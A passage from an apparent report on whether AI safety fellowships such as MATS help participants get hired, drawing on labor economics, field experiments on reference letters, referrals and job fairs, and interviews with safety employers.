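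Montgomery's model therefore predicts that firms will hire through their most productive workers. Hensvik and Skans (2012) tested this in *Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes*, using Swedish data on firms that recruited former coworkers of their staff. They found that employees with high aptitude, as measured by cognitive and non-cognitive tests, were more likely to be former coworkers of a new recruit.

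Mentors usually choose their fellows and then supervise them, so they know far more about them than the employees in Montgomery's model need to know about the friends they refer. Still, the model suggests that an employer who admires a mentor might be impressed by a fellow just because that mentor chose them. This effect would be hard to distinguish from the signal of getting into the program, since fellows often get in by being chosen by a mentor.

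In *Information channels in labor markets*, Casella and Hanaki added signaling like Spence's to Montgomery's model to test whether good public signals make personal connections less important, and found that firms still relied heavily on referrals. They explain that a signal has to be expensive to be informative, but referrals are then a cheaper way to serve the same purpose. An independent research paper that takes six unpaid months would be such a signal. It might convince a lab, but many able people can't afford to write one, and the lab can ask a mentor about a fellow for free.

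Connections also help candidates find jobs. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how emotionally intense the relationship is, how much they confide in each other and what they do for each other. A candidate's close friends tend to know one another and often hear the same news, so an acquaintance who moves in different circles is more likely to know of a vacancy the candidate hasn't heard about. Granovetter argued that when only one tie links two groups, it is almost always a weak one.

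Granovetter interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who found their job through a contact, nine had been seeing the contact at least twice a week, 30 less often than that but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. These numbers are small, and Watts points out in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* that Granovetter's paper is almost entirely qualitative. Granovetter mentions a colleague's objection that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job news might come through weak ties even if each strong tie were more useful. He had no data on people's whole networks to settle this.

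A fellow who talks to someone at a career fair forms a weak tie. The person at the stall can tell them about a job but can't vouch for their research, and news of a vacancy is less useful when employers advertise, as UK AISI normally has to. A mentor can both pass on news of jobs and vouch for the fellow's research, and is a much stronger tie by Granovetter's definition, at least in time spent. Granovetter traced job news to its source in 64 cases. In 25 of them, the person heard directly from an employer they already knew, and in 29 they heard through one intermediary, as a fellow would if their mentor knew the hiring manager. Longer chains were rare and brought information without influence. Granovetter remarks that hearing of a job fifth hand is no more of a recommendation than reading about it in a newspaper.

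### How long a credential should matter

Employers keep learning about people after hiring them, so a credential should matter less as a career goes on. *Learning and Wage Dynamics* (Farber and Gibbons, 1991) models this process. According to *Discrimination and learning* (Williams, 2015), lecture notes on the published version, the model makes the strong assumptions that all employers can see how much a worker produces each year, and that each year they pay exactly what they expect the worker to produce, given everything they have seen so far.

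In Farber and Gibbons's model, employers rely less on a worker's schooling over time, but the average wage gap between workers with more and less schooling stays the same. Employers' first guesses were right on average, so the errors cancel out as some graduates turn out better than expected and others worse. Anything related to ability that employers couldn't see at first, such as a test score, becomes more closely related to wages over time. Apart from ordinary growth with experience, wages follow a martingale, which means that past wages don't help predict whether a worker will next do better or worse than expected.

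In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) extended the model to test whether employers judge young workers by their education. They estimated how schooling and a test score that employers didn't see affected wages, and let both effects change with experience. If employers had been using schooling as a stand-in for ability, its effect should shrink as they learned about the ability itself. In data on 2,976 young American men, an extra year of education went with about 8% higher wages at the start of a career and 6% after ten years. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a military aptitude test made almost no difference at the start, but went with about 7% higher wages after ten years. Altonji and Pierret considered whether able workers' wages might instead have grown because they got more training. This could explain why the effect of the test score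 rose, but it is hard to see why it would make the effect of education fall.

If employers treat a fellowship the way employers in Altonji and Pierret's study treated education, the fellowship's name should help most with the first job and less with the next one. By then, employers can ask former colleagues and inspect several years of work. This is only an analogy, because the study measured men's wages across the whole economy and did not examine who got hired.

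The assumption that every employer sees a worker's output is far from true for fellows. Only the mentor sees their daily work, and everyone else sees at most a paper. A lab that employs the mentor can ask them about the fellow, and a host employer such as Anthropic has this information about all its fellows. Other employers depend on the mentor to pass it on, so they could reasonably give more weight to the program's name and the paper.

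### Tests that could separate the explanations

If employers respond mainly to the program's name, they should hire fellows with equally respected mentors at similar rates, whether those mentors work at labs that are hiring or at universities. An employer relying on the name alone might even make offers soon after admission, before a fellow has done any research.

Similar hiring rates across mentors wouldn't prove that the program's name was responsible, because all the mentors might write equally convincing references, or the program might have picked equally able people for all of them. The name could also matter even if the rates differed, because fellows with different mentors often work on different subjects. Interpretability fellows might do better than governance fellows in a given year only because more interpretability jobs were open.

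If mentor ties matter most, hires should cluster at the mentors' own employers, especially among fellows who worked closely with their mentors. But fellows often choose a mentor at a place they want to join, so comparing hiring rates can exaggerate the effect of the tie. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a lab hires six of the 20 fellows whose mentors work there (30%) and five of the 100 whose mentors work elsewhere (5%). If all 20 in the first group applied but only 20 in the second did, the lab hired 30% of applicants from the first group and 25% from the second, so most of the gap in hiring rates comes from who applied.

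In a discussion paper, Kugler found that American workers hired through referrals earned more than others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after she controlled for sector. She concluded that they earned more because referrals led to jobs in high-wage sectors, not because the workers were more able or better suited to their jobs.

A program like MATS could run a better test with the rankings it uses to match fellows and mentors. Researchers could look for pairs of fellows who ranked the same mentors in the same order and were ranked similarly by those mentors, but got different mentors because of a near tie. If the fellows whose mentors worked at a lab were hired there more often than their counterparts, ambition would be a less likely explanation. One cohort may have too few such pairs to learn much from.

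Mentors who change jobs offer another comparison. A fellow who chose a mentor at a nonprofit couldn't have done so to get into the lab that the mentor unexpectedly joined a year later. If former fellows often followed their mentors to new employers, that would be good evidence that the tie affects hiring. Johannes Treutlein, now at Anthropic with his former mentor Evan Hubinger, fits this pattern. But Anthropic has hired many safety researchers, and two people with the same interests might both have ended up there anyway.

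Comparing close collaborators with more distant ones doesn't isolate the effect of a mentor's reference. A mentor who gives one fellow five hours a week and another one hour may have noticed early on which of them was better. The extra hours may also have taught the fellow the methods that the mentor's lab uses, in which case the lab would be hiring for a skill. One could separate the effect of teaching from that of the reference by looking at jobs where the mentor had no chance to give one. Fellows who had learned more should do well there too.

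Altonji and Pierret mention a test by the economist James Albrecht that could apply here. If employers use education to judge workers, it should matter less when someone inside the firm has referred the worker, because the referral already provides some of the same information. By the same reasoning, a famous fellowship should help a candidate more if nobody at the lab knows them than if a trusted colleague recommends them. The test could mislead if the lab interviews every recommended candidate as a courtesy. The fellowship would then not affect which of them got interviews, even if interviewers still cared about it later.

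If papers matter most, offers should come after publication and go to fellows who did most of the work on good papers. The lead author should have an advantage over the third author of the same paper, even though both had the same program and supervisor. Researchers could test this with the team papers at LASR Labs. But the lead author may have been the best researcher on the team, and employers may have learned this from the supervisor rather than the paper.

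The timing of offers is also unreliable evidence of whether papers lead to them. Papers often appear several months after the main program, when many fellows are applying for jobs, so offers would tend to follow publication even if nobody read the papers. Employers can also read drafts, and a host employer has probably seen one before anyone else, so an offer made before publication could still be a response to the paper.

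Conference decisions might help show whether employers respond to a conference's approval. Among papers that reviewers found borderline, acceptance is partly luck, so researchers whose papers were narrowly accepted should be about as good as those whose papers were narrowly rejected. If the accepted researchers got more offers, employers would be responding to the conference's approval. If they didn't, employers might still be reading and judging the papers themselves, which this comparison can't detect.

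### Should employers rely on ties?

An employer that relies on people it knows will miss able people it doesn't know. Suppose the earlier market, where half the candidates are able, has 100 candidates. Firms hire 20 through contacts, and 16 of those are able. That leaves 34 able people among the other 80, or 42.5%. An employer would then be right to rate a typical applicant from the open pool slightly lower, even though none of those 80 people has become less able. As firms hire more through contacts, able people without contacts have to work harder to prove themselves.

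Spence's model shows how such a disadvantage can last, because employers in the model learn only from the people they hire. If a lab never hires anyone without a fellowship or a reference, it never finds out whether it was wrong about them. Spence also shows that two groups with the same abilities can get stuck with different requirements if employers can tell them apart. In his example, able men need 1.1 units of education to get the higher wage and able women need 1.9. Nationality could have a similar effect in AI safety. A strong researcher whom visa rules keep out of Anthropic's program might need two good papers to get the interview that a fellow gets with one.

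Referrers may also favor their friends, or people who remind them of themselves. In a working paper on call centers, trucking and high-tech firms, Burks and colleagues found that workers refer people who behave as they do. Unsafe workers tended to refer other unsafe workers. Referred workers brought in substantially higher profits on average, but the difference came from referrals by highly productive workers. A mentor could have a subtler bias, such as preferring fellows who share their views about which research matters. A lab that hired only on such recommendations might become less able to notice its own mistakes.

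One argument for trusting referrals is that the referrer's reputation is at stake. Spence observes that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, but that more prominent participants can. Mentors are in a good position to do so. If Nanda oversold one of his former fellows to a colleague, the colleague would probably trust his next recommendation less. A mentor who recommends someone for their own team has an even stronger reason to be honest, because they will have to work with that person. A professor who writes dozens of letters a year to employers they will never hear from again risks little by being too kind, and some hiring managers in AI safety do discount such letters.

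Mentors' concern for their reputations does more to prevent favoritism than missed talent. If a mentor recommends a friend who is a weak candidate, the employer will eventually notice, but if the mentor forgets an excellent fellow or never meets an excellent candidate, nobody finds out and the mentor's reputation doesn't suffer. Even a reputable mentor's recommendations aren't all equally informative. A mentor with a vacancy will probably offer it to their favorite fellow and recommend the others elsewhere, so another lab would be wise to ask whether the mentor had a job to offer and who got it.

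An employer can use references and still protect itself against these problems by giving outsiders the same work test as people with recommendations, and occasionally hiring one who does well. It can then learn from those hires whether its doubts about strangers are justified. Grading the tests takes staff time, and a small nonprofit with three senior researchers may reasonably decide that it can't grade 400 of them, but a lab with thousands of employees has less reason not to do it.

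## Experiments on references, referrals and job fairs in other labor markets

Economic models predict how employers will respond to a letter or a referral, but those predictions need to be tested against data. The best data come from experiments that randomized who got a letter, a recommendation or an invitation to a job fair. None of these experiments took place in AI safety.

### The missing experiment in AI safety

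*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs, including MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a randomized trial, a comparison with a matched control group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The audit was about whether programs measure their own effects, not what employers look at, but it would probably have found any program that had randomized references or introductions. No employer seems to have published an experiment on its own safety hiring either.

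In the discussion under the audit, one reader proposed that MATS admit people at random from its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so MATS can't make them take someone chosen by lottery. He also worried about wasting the best mentors' time, and pointed out that the most important results take six to 18 months to appear.

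Thomas-Walters prefers a design that would compare applicants who scored just above a program's cutoff with those who scored just below it, to see who was working in AI safety 18 months later. This needs no lottery, because differences between scores that close are probably mostly luck. In one set of ratings that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers, and the two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

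Either design would need many participants. If a program admitted 100 applicants and turned away 100 equally good ones, and about half of each group found safety jobs, the margin of error on the difference would be 14 percentage points. A real effect of ten points could easily be missed. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about four points, which is one reason Thomas-Walters wants programs to pool their data.

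Even a perfect admissions lottery would only test the fellowship as a whole. One reader suggested giving applicants who lost a certificate saying that they had been selected but hadn't won the lottery. This was meant to make the lottery fairer, but it would also help researchers. Certificate holders would have much of the program's signal to employers and none of its mentoring, so employers' interest in them would show roughly how much the program's name helps candidates.

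Economists often study hiring by sending employers many fictitious applications that differ in one detail. This would be hard to do in AI safety, where there are few employers and many of their staff know one another. A recruiter could find out within minutes that an applicant had never attended MATS. The closest causal evidence therefore comes from larger markets, where employers choose among strangers.

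### Letters from people who supervised the worker

Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, worked with South Africa's Department of Labour to help unemployed young people get reference letters from former employers. They designed a form for employers to rate the person's skills and encouraged 441 people to get one filled in; 31% returned a completed form. The researchers then applied on their behalf for entry-level jobs in fields such as retail, cleaning and call centers, and randomly varied which applications included the letter.

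Across 2,050 applications, employers responded to 4.2% of those without a letter and 6.7% of those with one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the letters probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The rate of interview requests was 1.5 points higher with a letter, though the interval for that difference just includes zero. Almost all of the benefit went to women.

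The letters also helped employers choose better. All the applicants had taken a test of math and literacy, but employers never saw the scores. Scoring one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of a response by 2.6 percentage points with a letter, but only 0.6 without one.

Higher ratings raised the chance of an interview, but that chance dropped sharply when a letter gave top marks in every category. Abel and colleagues think employers didn't believe such letters. The employers were wrong, since the people with perfect letters did best on the test. Only about 15 people (11%) had perfect letters, so the result needs repeating. But it fits the idea of a calibrated reference, since these employers didn't know the letter writers. A safety mentor who mentions a fellow's weaknesses may be helping the fellow.

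To test whether reference letters led to jobs as well as employer responses, Abel and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,267 other job seekers and encouraged a random half of them to get letters. After three months, 11.7% of the women who weren't encouraged were working, and the rate was 5.9 percentage points higher among the women who were (confidence interval 0.4 to 11.4). Men saw no benefit. For both sexes together, the gain was 1.9 points and could easily have been chance.

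Few people had reference letters before the study, mainly because they hadn't asked for them. Among those who tried to get one after the researchers encouraged them, only about 4% said they failed because the employer refused. The existing letters were of little use, since only 28% of a small sample described the worker's skills.

The second large experiment on letters took place in New York, where the city pays tens of thousands of young people to work for six weeks each summer. Heller and Kessler (2021), in *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, surveyed supervisors about these workers and used software to turn the answers into letters of recommendation. They randomly chose which workers could get one. Of the 43,409 participants in the main sample, 8,780 received letters.

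Being sent a letter raised the chance of having a job in the following year by about three percentage points, from roughly 70%. It also added $1,349, or 4.9%, to earnings over four years. The earnings estimate is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to about $2,700.

The letters seem to have worked by changing employers' minds rather than by making young people more confident. Heller and Kessler tested this by advertising a job of their own to 4,000 participants. Those in the letter group were no more likely to apply, or to ask for a harder and better-paid version of the job, but 16.5% of their applications included a letter of recommendation, compared with 4.5% in the control group. Heller and Kessler are a little more cautious in the abstract of the final version (2024), where they claim only that the letters "may help employers".

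Employers also seem to have paid attention to what the letters said. Young people whose supervisors rated them "very good" or better had lasting gains in employment and earnings, while those rated "good" or worse did not, though the gap between the two groups is clearer in some years than in others. The ratings also predicted later earnings in the control group, where nobody got a letter, even after Heller and Kessler allowed for work history and background.

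Heller and Kessler compare the letters' effect with that of the summer program itself. An earlier study had found that taking part raised employment the next year by only 1.2 percentage points, mostly because people came back for another summer. The letter's effect was about two and a half times as large. The ratio is rough because the two studies covered different years, but none of the other experiments comes closer to comparing a program with a supervisor's recommendation. However, New York's program accepts applications from any resident aged 14 to 24, so an employer can infer little from a place on it. An employer should be able to infer much more from admission to MATS or Astra.

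The result also applies only to favorable letters, because supervisors could decline to write one and the software left out bad ratings. Among students with below-average grades, those who got a letter were 5.7 percentage points less likely to finish high school on time, apparently because they were working instead.

### Referrals, and working with the person who referred you

Company records cover only the people who were hired, which makes it hard to tell from them whether referred workers are better. To avoid this problem, Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, became an employer on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and asked workers in the Philippines to recommend others. They then hired every referred applicant who would work for $3 an hour or less, and hired applicants from a random sample of other workers on the same terms.

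Four months later, Pallais and Sands invented another company and offered jobs to all 435 of these people. The referrers had no connection with the new company, so nobody had to worry about embarrassing a friend. The referred workers still submitted work on 76% of days, about 11 percentage points more often than the others (interval 2 to 20), and were about 20 percentage points more likely to want to continue (interval 8 to 31).

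An employer couldn't have learned this from the workers' résumés, since the gap was just as large after Pallais and Sands accounted for experience, past ratings and qualifications. A short work test wouldn't have shown all of it either. The first job had six days of work, and knowing who had been referred helped predict performance on the last day even after the researchers accounted for the previous five. An AI safety employer who has a fellow's work test might therefore still learn something from the mentor. But the workers in this study were answering simple questions about a table of flights, so the referrals mostly predicted diligence, which is much easier to judge than whether someone can choose a good research question.

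This part of the study also has the weakness that referrals weren't randomized. When Pallais and Sands invited people to apply, 68% of referred workers did, compared with 6% of the others. The non-referred workers who applied may have been unusual in ways that a résumé doesn't show.

Some referrers were much better than others. Reliable workers tended to refer reliable people, as Montgomery's model of referrals predicts. People referred by the least reliable fifth of referrers did worse than people with no referral. Workers also referred close contacts who looked weaker on paper but performed better than their résumés suggested. Similarly, a fellow with an unimpressive CV who is recommended by a mentor may perform better than the CV suggests.

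Pallais and Sands also sent some referrers, chosen at random, daily reports on the person they had referred, and implied that the referrer's own promotion depended on how that person did. This made no clear difference to the referred workers' performance, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that referred workers do well because they are afraid of letting their referrer down.

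In a separate experiment, they also varied whom people worked with. Pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service announcement. Referred workers submitted matching slogans about a third of the time when paired with someone else's referrer. The rate was 37 percentage points higher (interval 31 to 44) when they were paired with their own.

A fellow who joins their mentor's team has already worked with the mentor for months, and the two may get more done together than two equally able strangers would. The mentor would then be right to hire the fellow even without special knowledge of the fellow's ability, but another lab that hired the same person wouldn't get the same benefit. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish this from a mentor hiring a fellow because they have seen how good the fellow is.

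Pallais and Sands also used their data to simulate an ordinary employer who saw résumés and referrals and hired the more promising half of applicants. The employer would have hired 79% of the referred workers and 9% of the rest. The two groups of hires would have performed almost equally well, because the few unreferred workers hired had excellent résumés. So even if a safety lab finds its referred and unreferred researchers equally good, referrals may still help predict performance, because the lab may have held unreferred applicants to a higher standard.

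Referral schemes can also help employers in ways that have little to do with the people referred. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly introduced such schemes in a grocery chain. Staff turnover fell by 15%, even though referrals rose only modestly. Most of the improvement came from workers who had not been referred, and the best-supported explanation is that staff liked being involved in hiring. Larger bonuses increased the number of referrals but lowered their quality.

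### Acquaintances and introductions

LinkedIn has tested Granovetter's idea that acquaintances are especially useful for finding jobs. In experiments in 2015 and 2019, it randomly varied how many of the new contacts it suggested to users were weak ties, meaning people with few connections in common with the user. The experiments included more than 20 million people, who made about two billion new connections.

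Moderately weak ties led to the most job moves. A new contact who shared a few connections with the user was more useful than one who shared almost none or a great many. When the researchers measured ties by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most useful. According to MIT News, weak ties were particularly useful in more digital industries, which presumably include AI. Strong ties were more useful in less digital industries.

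The researchers counted a job move whenever someone joined a company where a contact already worked, at least a year after the two had connected. They couldn't see whether the contact had passed on a vacancy, recommended the person or done nothing. Even the strong ties began with an automatic suggestion on a website, so they are very different from four months of research supervision. The study gives fellows a good reason to talk to people outside their mentor's circle, but it doesn't show that someone they meet at a poster session will help them more than their mentor.

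The closest match to an introduction by program staff is an experiment on oDesk. In *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking*, Horton (2012) tested the effect of sending some employers a list of candidates that an algorithm had picked for their vacancy. The lists raised the share of vacancies filled by nearly 17% among one group of employers, which would mean, for example, filling about 47 out of 100 jobs instead of 40.

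Pallais and Sands, who describe a later version of Horton's study, add that the people hired through the recommendations did no better than other hires. An introduction can therefore lead to a job by saving an employer time, even if it carries no extra information about the candidate's quality. Constellation's staff know the fellows they introduce, so they could in principle recommend better candidates than the algorithm did. But an employer with 400 applications for one post doesn't have the problem Horton's employers had, and may have little use for another candidate.

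### A first job, a public rating and a certificate

Someone who has never had a supervisor can't get a supervisor's letter, and employers may be reluctant to be the first to hire them. To study this problem, Pallais (2016), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, randomly divided 3,767 oDesk workers who had applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs into three groups. She didn't hire the first group, hired the second and gave them the site's usual public rating, and hired the third and gave them a more detailed review.

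According to Heller and Kessler's summary, workers with no history on the site benefited from being hired and rated, while those with some experience there benefited from the more detailed review. Pallais followed the workers for about two months, so the study can't show whether the advantage lasted.

This experiment resembles a short fellowship, in that newcomers did a brief paid job and received a judgment that other employers could see. Ten hours of data entry teaches little, so the newcomers probably benefited because later employers could see their rating. Fellows learn a lot in three months, so it is much harder to tell whether employers want them for their new skills or for the fellowship's assessment of them.

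oDesk also offers a parallel to the program signal. It had agencies, groups of workers who paid part of their earnings to the agency and could list their membership on their résumés. As Pallais and Sands report, Stanton and Thomas found that employers were more willing to hire inexperienced workers who belonged to an agency, and paid them more. Membership mattered less once workers had ratings of their own. This was not an experiment, but it is what one would expect if a fellowship's name mattered most for the first job. There is also a warning in Pallais and Sands's own data, where agency members did worse than other workers with similar résumés.

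Carranza and colleagues tested the skills of young job seekers in South Africa and gave some of them, chosen at random, a certificate of their results to show employers. This raised employment by about five percentage points. Others, who got their results in a form they couldn't easily share, changed their beliefs about their own skills and how they searched for work much as the first group did, but their employment rose by less. So part of the benefit came from job seekers learning about their own skills, and part from employers learning about them too.

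Like a certificate, a published paper gives employers some evidence of ability, but it may not show what each author can do. A standard work test that several safety employers accepted would be more like a certificate, and the South African results suggest it could help people without connections.

### Job fairs

Abebe and colleagues chose at random which young job seekers and firms to invite to job fairs in Addis Ababa. The fairs produced only about one hire for every ten firms that attended. Job seekers had expected better pay than the firms were offering, and firms had expected better candidates than they met.

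The fairs had a larger effect later, which a count of hires made through them would not have included. Job seekers and firms both lowered their expectations and searched harder through other channels, and job seekers with less education ended up with better work.

Beam found something similar in the rural Philippines, where she randomly offered people vouchers to attend a fair for jobs overseas. In the following months, those who had gone because of a voucher were about ten percentage points more likely to have a formal job in the Philippines, but no more likely to work abroad. They were also more likely to look for work outside their own region, so the fair may have changed their idea of what jobs were available.

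If SPAR's and MATS's events work the same way, counting offers would be a poor way to judge them. A fellow might learn at a stall that an organization wants engineers far more than theorists, spend the next three months on engineering, and get a job somewhere that had no stall. But fellows have probably already read the job advertisements and talked to people in the field, so they may have fewer mistaken expectations to correct than someone in a remote province. The effect could be larger for SPAR's part-time participants, many of whom have never worked in AI safety. SPAR could test this by inviting a random half of them to the part of its fair reserved for participants and asking both halves what they applied for over the next six months.

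### Scientists who just won or just missed a grant

The experiments on letters, referrals and fairs mostly involved low-paid or entry-level work. For research careers, some of the best evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher divided similar people almost at random. Thomas-Walters recommends this study, by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), as a model for evaluating fellowships. It examined a Dutch grant for scientists who had recently finished their doctorates. The funder awarded grants to applicants whom reviewers scored above a cutoff.

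Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff had nearly identical scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much further research funding. If narrowly succeeding in one application can have this effect, admission to a selective fellowship could matter a great deal, even for someone no better than the best rejected applicant.

The name on the CV is only one possible reason for the gap. The winners also had the grant money, which gave them more time to produce results that later reviewers would admire. And part of the gap arose because people who had narrowly lost stopped applying for other grants. Similarly, if rejected applicants to an AI safety fellowship get discouraged and go back to software engineering, fewer of them will end up in safety jobs, and the fellowship will seem to have helped its fellows more than it did. To learn what employers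 think, researchers would have to compare how often fellows and rejected applicants get offers when they apply for the same jobs.

### How far this applies to safety labs

The most consistent finding is that employers respond to believable information about people they don't know. They responded to reference letters in South Africa and New York and to public ratings on oDesk, where they had little else to go on. Safety labs face the same problem when a stranger applies, so they probably respond to similar information too. Introductions and job fairs, by contrast, seem to help people find each other or search more sensibly, without giving employers much information about who is good.

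The size of the effect in South Africa is no guide to what a fellow should expect. A letter there raised the response rate by 2.5 percentage points, or 60%. Suppose half of the fellows who apply for a certain kind of safety job already get an interview. If a letter added the same number of points, 52.5% would get an interview, and if it raised the rate by the same proportion, 80% would. We can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to the truth.

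Reference letters may have a smaller effect in AI safety. Fellows have already passed a program's tests and interviews, and often have code or a paper that an employer can inspect, so employers have less doubt for a letter to resolve. Many safety employers also run their own work tests, which would give them some of the same information as a good letter.

But safety mentors know their fellows far better than the people in these experiments knew the workers they vouched for. The New York supervisors had six weeks with a teenager, often in a first job, and workers who referred friends on oDesk might never have seen them work. A mentor may have spent most of a year with a fellow, and the employer may already know the mentor's standards. A short test can't settle whether someone can do independent research, so if that is what labs most want to know, a mentor's opinion could count for more than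 any of these letters did.

A missing reference may also count against an applicant when the employer knows who could have written one. In South Africa, almost nobody attached a letter, so employers had no reason to think badly of an applicant without one. In AI safety, a hiring manager who knows that a fellow spent six months with a particular mentor may wonder why that mentor isn't recommending them. A trial that gave extra letters to some fellows could therefore harm the others.

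The New York experiment had little risk of this, because it sent fewer than 9,000 letters into a labor market with about a million young people. Safety employers have far fewer jobs to fill. If five fellows apply for the only opening on a team, a strong letter may decide which one gets it, but the other four will still need work.

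## What hiring managers and job advertisements say they look for

In the last three months of 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with safety employers to find out what persuades them to hire someone. It chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. The sample therefore wasn't random, and it probably includes many employers who already know MATS and hire its fellows.

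John Teichman alone conducted and analyzed all the interviews and wrote the report, so the findings depend a good deal on how he understood the conversations. The report rarely gives the number of people who held a particular view. It also draws on fewer interviews about governance jobs than about technical ones.

### Why a shortage of supervisors favors people the employer knows

According to MATS, the shortage of senior researchers leads employers to prefer people whom they or a trusted colleague have worked with. A senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people well, so an organization may have money for new staff but nobody to supervise them. It therefore wants people who can choose their own research direction and be useful immediately, and hiring someone who needs a lot of help is a serious mistake.

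Invented numbers can illustrate how this makes employers more demanding. Suppose a good hire has a value of 1 to an organization and a bad one has a value of −0.5. On average, the organization gains by hiring anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being suitable. In the earlier example, where 40% of a program's alumni were suitable, it could hire any of them. But if a bad hire has a value of −3, the chance has to be above 75%. An alumnus with an ordinary paper, at 47%, falls well short of that. A strong endorsement from a mentor is just enough, at 77%, and the rare excellent paper is more than enough, at 87%.

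The shortage of supervisors explains why employers want strong evidence, but not why that evidence has to be a reference, since a long work test would do equally well if it were as informative. The argument also considers only the harm of hiring the wrong person, not the loss from turning away someone excellent.

Some larger organizations had enough capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. A lack of supervisors therefore can't be the reason they are selective.

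*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also found a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Those documents presumably include MATS's earlier work, so the review isn't independent confirmation.

### Mentor evaluations, longer observation and four-week trials

The people MATS interviewed suggested several ways to give employers better evidence about fellows. One was for fellows to leave with a structured mentor evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. The interviewees found ordinary academic references of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

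A standard form would make it easier to compare fellows who had the same mentor, but different mentors might still rate the same work differently. Mentors would also know that a lukewarm evaluation could keep a fellow from getting a job, and might start giving everyone high marks. A program could discourage this by showing employers how each mentor had rated all their previous fellows, without naming those fellows.

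Employers also wanted to observe candidates for longer than the usual three months. But some wanted a four-week trial used only to decide whom to hire. They thought they could assess four to five times as many people this way, but that less research would get done.

These proposals conflict. If three months isn't long enough to judge someone's independence, four weeks isn't either. But a short trial could still show whether a person works quickly and fits in with the team, and it would give a chance to people nobody in the field knows. An organization that can supervise four people at a time for 48 weeks a year could try out 48 people for four weeks each, 16 for 12 weeks, or about five for nine months. It could also give many people short trials and the best of them long projects. Nanda's selection for MATS works roughly like this, with a five-week online phase before the main program.

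Short trials would be harder on candidates than fellowships are. Someone with a job can't easily take four weeks off for a small chance of an offer, and if they don't get one, they have little to show for it. A fellow who doesn't get an offer may at least have a paper and a mentor.

### Production jobs and AI agents

What employers want also depends on the job. MATS found that safety research at frontier labs is separate from the work of building safeguards into products. Engineers who build safeguards might have to make a model produce less harmful output without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. They need senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop, and nobody can study this work from outside a lab. Labs therefore fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

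Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they know a lot about a subject such as evaluating language models. In the 2025 interview with Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda said the engineering skill that tech companies value is the ability to work in a codebase with hundreds of contributors. He said this skill was much harder to learn outside those companies, but that a fantastic researcher could make up for lacking it.

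MATS's interviewees suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to practice on. This might help, but fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI get little experience working in a lab's internal codebase, because Anthropic's fellows mostly use outside tools and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems.

Employers told MATS that AI coding tools help senior engineers more than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when an AI agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. Some lab teams said the way they work had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving toward agents that write entire features. Within two to five years, employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems.

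In its June 2026 advertisement for Bloom's team, Model Transparency, the AI Security Institute requires all applicants to be able to build and supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work.

A paper may also be weaker evidence of its author's technical skill if an AI agent can write the code and run the experiments. The mentor still knows which decisions the fellow made, so employers might rely more on mentors, or on tests where they can watch a candidate work with agents.

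### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS had done a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024, when yams (a username), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 anonymous interviews. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which presents the results, sorts people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors link theory to experiments to come up with new research directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

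Safety teams at labs wanted experienced Iterators most, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 put Amplifiers first. Few employers wanted more Connectors. Most small organizations already had one in their founder and were hiring people to work on the founder's ideas.

To identify Iterators, yams and colleagues recommend looking at output. If two researchers have spent equally long in academia and one has many more papers of the same quality, that person is the better Iterator. The same goes for someone who gets the same score on a coding test in less time. Most interviewees thought that identifying a good Connector took long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

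Papers and tests may be most useful for hiring people to run experiments, and a mentor's opinion for hiring people with original ideas. In late 2025 employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. If they are right, mentors' opinions could become more important without employers trusting them any more than they do now.

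Employers' predictions may not be reliable. In 2024 the interviewees disagreed about what the field would need in future. A reader later asked how well the 2024 report had held up, and MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked but that the three types still seemed useful.

Readers raised other problems with the 2024 study. One who worked on interpretability at Anthropic said managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. The reply was that each new manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a team whose most urgent need is a manager can still hire more Iterators overall. Another reader compared asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Someone with a new research direction might do better to start an organization,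 as Hobbhahn did.

### The case for tests and visible work

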